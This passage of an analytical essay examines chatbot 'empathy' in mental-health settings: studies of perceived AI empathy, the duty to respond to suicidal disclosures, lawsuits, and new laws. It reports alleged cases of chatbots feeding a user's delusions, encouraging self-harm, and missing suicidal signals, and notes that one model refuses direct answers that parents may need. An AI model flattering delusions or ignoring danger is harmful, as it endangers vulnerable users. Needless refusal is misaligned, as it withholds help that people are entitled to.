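Turkle also describes giving a talk at her college reunion, where she demonstrated ChatGPT's sympathetic voice and then argued that chatbots cannot know or hear us. Over the next few days, her classmates asked her to help them put it on their phones. In Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), she acknowledges that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying. This worries her, but a defender of chatbots could cite that satisfaction as evidence that the comfort is real.

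### Do people mind that nobody means it?

An obvious reply to the deception argument is that users know they are talking to a machine, just as people who receive a printed condolence card know that the printer isn't grieving. In the SimSensei experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a computer program chose Ellie's replies, and those participants could hardly have thought that the program felt sympathy.

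But knowing that an agent is a program doesn't always stop people from responding to it. Most participants in Warren-Smith and colleagues' experiment suspected that "Sam" was a chatbot, and they still wrote more to Sam than to the openly labeled program. Dolan notes that the researchers do not recommend misleading people, especially vulnerable ones. Film music also moves people who know its purpose, but few people consider this wrong because the audience chose to be moved. A patient in a screening interview hasn't asked to be made more talkative.

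*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants on whether people value empathy less when they think it comes from an AI. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

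The difference depended on what kind of empathy the reply expressed. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that people rated replies that mainly showed understanding almost the same under both labels. The human label helped when the reply claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. People seem willing to believe that a machine understands their situation, but not that it cares, as a reply like "I'm sorry to hear that" claims.

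*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found much less resistance to AI. In the first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People had written half the texts and GPT-4 the other half. The researchers labeled the texts as human, as AI, or not at all, regardless of who had written them. The table shows the average rating of the advice's quality, out of 5.

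| Who wrote the advice | Labeled "human" | No label | Labeled "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The AI's advice scored higher under every label (d = 0.41), and the label had no significant effect. The second finding is less secure than it sounds, because the researchers required a p-value below 0.01 and the label's was 0.038, which would pass the usual 5% test. They also excluded 288 of the 931 participants for not correctly recalling their instructions, so the experiment has the same weakness as the SimSensei one.

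Both sets of results may be right. Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice meant for somebody else. Rubin and colleagues' participants wrote about their own troubles and then read a reply addressed to them, which is closer to what happens with Ellie. People judging advice mostly want to know whether it is good, but people who have just confided something may also want to know whether anybody cares.

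If so, users get less than they would from a person, and a designer has a motive to hide it. Suspicion of AI can also affect how people judge replies from real people. In the same nine studies, participants found a "human" reply less empathic when they suspected that an AI had helped write it.

The deception argument is partly right, but it focuses on the false feeling, which may not matter most. "I'm sorry to hear that" usually also implies that the speaker will do something if necessary. A bored hospital receptionist may say it all day without feeling sorry, but she will still fetch a nurse if a patient collapses. When a program uses the phrase and nobody is there to fetch a nurse, the false implication that help is available can do far more damage than the false feeling.

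### Who is vulnerable

American rules on research with human subjects require additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners and people with an impaired ability to make decisions. This list is convenient for ethics boards, but it leaves out most of the people who could be harmed by confiding in a program. Defining vulnerability by situation is more useful here. A person is vulnerable in a conversation if a bad reply could seriously harm them and they would struggle to recognize that it was bad or turn to someone else. Someone can become vulnerable within months, for example after losing their job and no longer sleeping.

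Lucas and colleagues' 2017 article on soldiers states, "No vulnerable populations were involved." This is correct by the usual list of vulnerable groups, since the participants were competent adults who had signed a consent form, but it is doubtful by the definition above. The National Guard members in the first study had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The researchers were looking for trauma symptoms that they expected people to hide, and the participants' employer held the records that could affect their careers. Nobody in the unit declined to take part, which may reflect enthusiasm or the difficulty of being the only one to refuse.

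The second study gives some indication of how depending on an institution affects what people report. Active-duty participants reported an average of 0.16 symptoms out of three, and veterans reported 1.27. Few participants were on active duty, and those who were may have been healthier. But fear for their careers would produce the same pattern, and there was no sign that Ellie narrowed the gap.

A listener that doesn't judge is especially valuable to people who fear what a human would do with the truth, such as a teenager who thinks a teacher would call her parents or a man who thinks a doctor would send him to a hospital. They are often also the people with the most to lose from such a listener. Their fears are sometimes exaggerated, but sometimes the reaction they fear is what would keep them safe. By confiding in a listener that won't react, they avoid embarrassment but also lose that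 protection.

A person with psychosis, who has lost touch with reality, may tell a friend that the neighbors are sending coded messages. The friend will probably express doubt, which is unwelcome and may end the conversation, but the person has at least heard that someone disagrees. A program designed to be agreeable may instead ask what the messages mean. Cooperman quotes Turkle's finding that chatbots designed for empathy and engagement overlooked paranoia and disordered thinking and mistook violent language for empowerment. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

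Isolation is dangerous because nobody else is around to notice when something is wrong. If a woman who sees her sister every week gets poor advice from a chatbot, her sister may still tell her that she looks unwell.

None of this makes a nonjudgmental listener bad in general. Someone who tells a program about impotence or a drinking habit has little need for a person who will contradict them or alert others. The danger is greatest when a user confides something that requires someone to act.

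### Asking creates a duty to respond

Reviews of the research have found that asking people about suicide does not make them more suicidal, so an interviewer need not avoid the subject for fear of planting the idea. But the interviewer does need to be able to respond to the answer. For this reason, researchers often choose the PHQ-8, which omits the question about self-harm, when nobody will be available to follow up on worrying answers.

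The duty of care grows with the effort made to draw out a disclosure. A company that sells paper diaries owes little to someone who writes about despair in one. But an interviewer who spends ten minutes winning a person's trust, asks about their darkest moments and encourages them to say more has brought about the disclosure and owes them a proper response.

The SimSensei team's published procedure includes one measure for distress, a set of closing questions meant to restore a better mood. The 2017 article describes no procedure for helping a participant who became very upset or spoke of suicide. The university's ethics board approved the study and may well have required one, and staff were presumably nearby, but Lucas and colleagues had told the soldiers that nobody would observe them during the interview. In the earlier Wizard of Oz sessions, hidden operators heard every word and could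 have fetched help, but the automated interviews had no operators.

People seem to be less guarded when they think nobody is listening, but if nobody is listening, nobody can step in. This is a problem for any machine meant to invite confessions. Ellie could not step in either, because under its published rules it would answer a short remark about wanting to die with only the usual request to say more.

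A clinic could solve this fairly cheaply. Before asking anything personal, the program would explain what happens if someone seems to be in danger. It would then check the conversation for signs of danger and alert a nurse down the hall. The warning would probably make a few patients hold back, which is a real loss, but the alternative is to collect their most dangerous thoughts with no means of acting on them.

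A company with hundreds of millions of users can't do the same. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the people in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 of every million users would be in danger, and the detector would flag 1,425 of them. It would also flag 9,985 of the others, so only one in eight of the people flagged would be in danger.

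If a clinic used the same detector with 1,000 patients, 50 of them in danger, it would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 10. About five out of six alerts would be right, and a nurse could see all 58 people. A general-purpose chatbot can respond to every flag only with something that does little harm when the flag is wrong, such as a gentle question and a crisis line number, and has to save human review for a small share of cases. Companies that offer companionship to the public therefore take on a duty they can only partly meet.

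### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

In a 2025 test at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels by how risky a direct answer would be. None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the three levels in between. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer directly, which is safer for some questions but can withhold facts that a worried parent needs.

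In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 91% of its updated GPT-5 model's replies met the company's standards in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI picked hard cases, the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how many suicidal users got a bad reply. The 91% offers little reassurance, since OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test.

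Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the current ones. A more lasting limitation is that the RAND team asked isolated questions, whereas someone who confides in a chatbot may talk to it for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Tests of single questions can't detect this failure, and lonely users are especially likely to have long conversations.

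### Lawsuits over deaths

The first case to attract wide attention concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI character. His mother sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with her and several other families. In October, Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, so families with unsettled claims may recover little.

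Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. Most accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product. One comes from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died in April 2026. According to the complaint, Mathias told the chatbot in March that he was thinking of suicide, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed this suit and two others in October.

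In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The lawsuits families have brought against OpenAI over deaths depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a design defect caused the harm, without proving that anyone was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service, to which those stricter standards don't apply. The families answer that the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this choice is the defect. The question was still open at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

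These are allegations, and the families' lawyers chose which messages to quote. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and some of the people who died might have died without a chatbot. A complete transcript can show how the program responded to someone in danger, but not whether a better response would have saved them. But the duty to respond doesn't depend on certainty that the response would work, and nobody would excuse a counselor who ignored a suicidal client on the grounds that help might have failed.

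### New laws and official guidance

In August 2025, Illinois passed the strictest law on AI therapy. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public there, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for support such as keeping notes. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states.

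That last rule seems to prohibit giving clinicians measurements of distress, which was SimSensei's purpose. A general-purpose chatbot that never claims to provide therapy appears to fall outside the law, although people may use it only for therapy. Illinois has therefore put its tightest limits on the setting where a trained person would be there to respond.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, instead lets companies offer companion chatbots if they publish a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office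 of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue.

This law comes close to creating a legal duty to respond. But it doesn't set a standard for how often a chatbot must recognize someone in danger, so a procedure could meet the requirement without working. The reminders address the deception argument, but they may not do much, since people respond to warmth even when they know it comes from a chatbot.

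Federal regulators have mostly been gathering information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. That November, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration discussed how the agency should evaluate mental health devices that use generative AI. It had not authorized any such devices at the time. The same month, the American Psychological Association advised the public not to rely on chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional.

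### What forbidding the tools would cost

The Association's advice is sensible for someone who can see a professional, but many people face a wait of months, can't afford the fee, or will not tell any human being what is wrong. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recalls that some of Weizenbaum's contemporaries, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, already looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone. It also quotes Weizenbaum's answer that computers should not get "tasks that demand wisdom" until someone has found a way to make them wise. But withholding computers until then would not give wise care to people who now get no help at all.

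A ban also affects the careful programs first. Festor and colleagues cite surveys in which a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support and 52% of American teenagers regularly used it as a conversation partner. Those people will keep telling their troubles to whatever program is on their phones. If the law discourages clinics and universities from building supervised alternatives, the programs that remain will have no staff to step in as the Therabot team did 15 times.

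A better rule would let a program invite people to talk about trauma or suicide only if its operator shows that the program recognizes danger in long conversations and that a human can respond. People who only want a patient listener after an ordinary bad day need much less protection, and if the state treated them all as patients in crisis, it would take away something harmless that they like.

Clinics could also offer patients a human reader, which no program can simulate. The Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that some participants in Rubin's experiments chose to wait for a human who would only read what they had written, without replying. Even a clinic with too few therapists could provide this. Ellie could question patients in the evening, with someone on call for emergencies, and a nurse could read the answers by morning and tell each patient she had read them.
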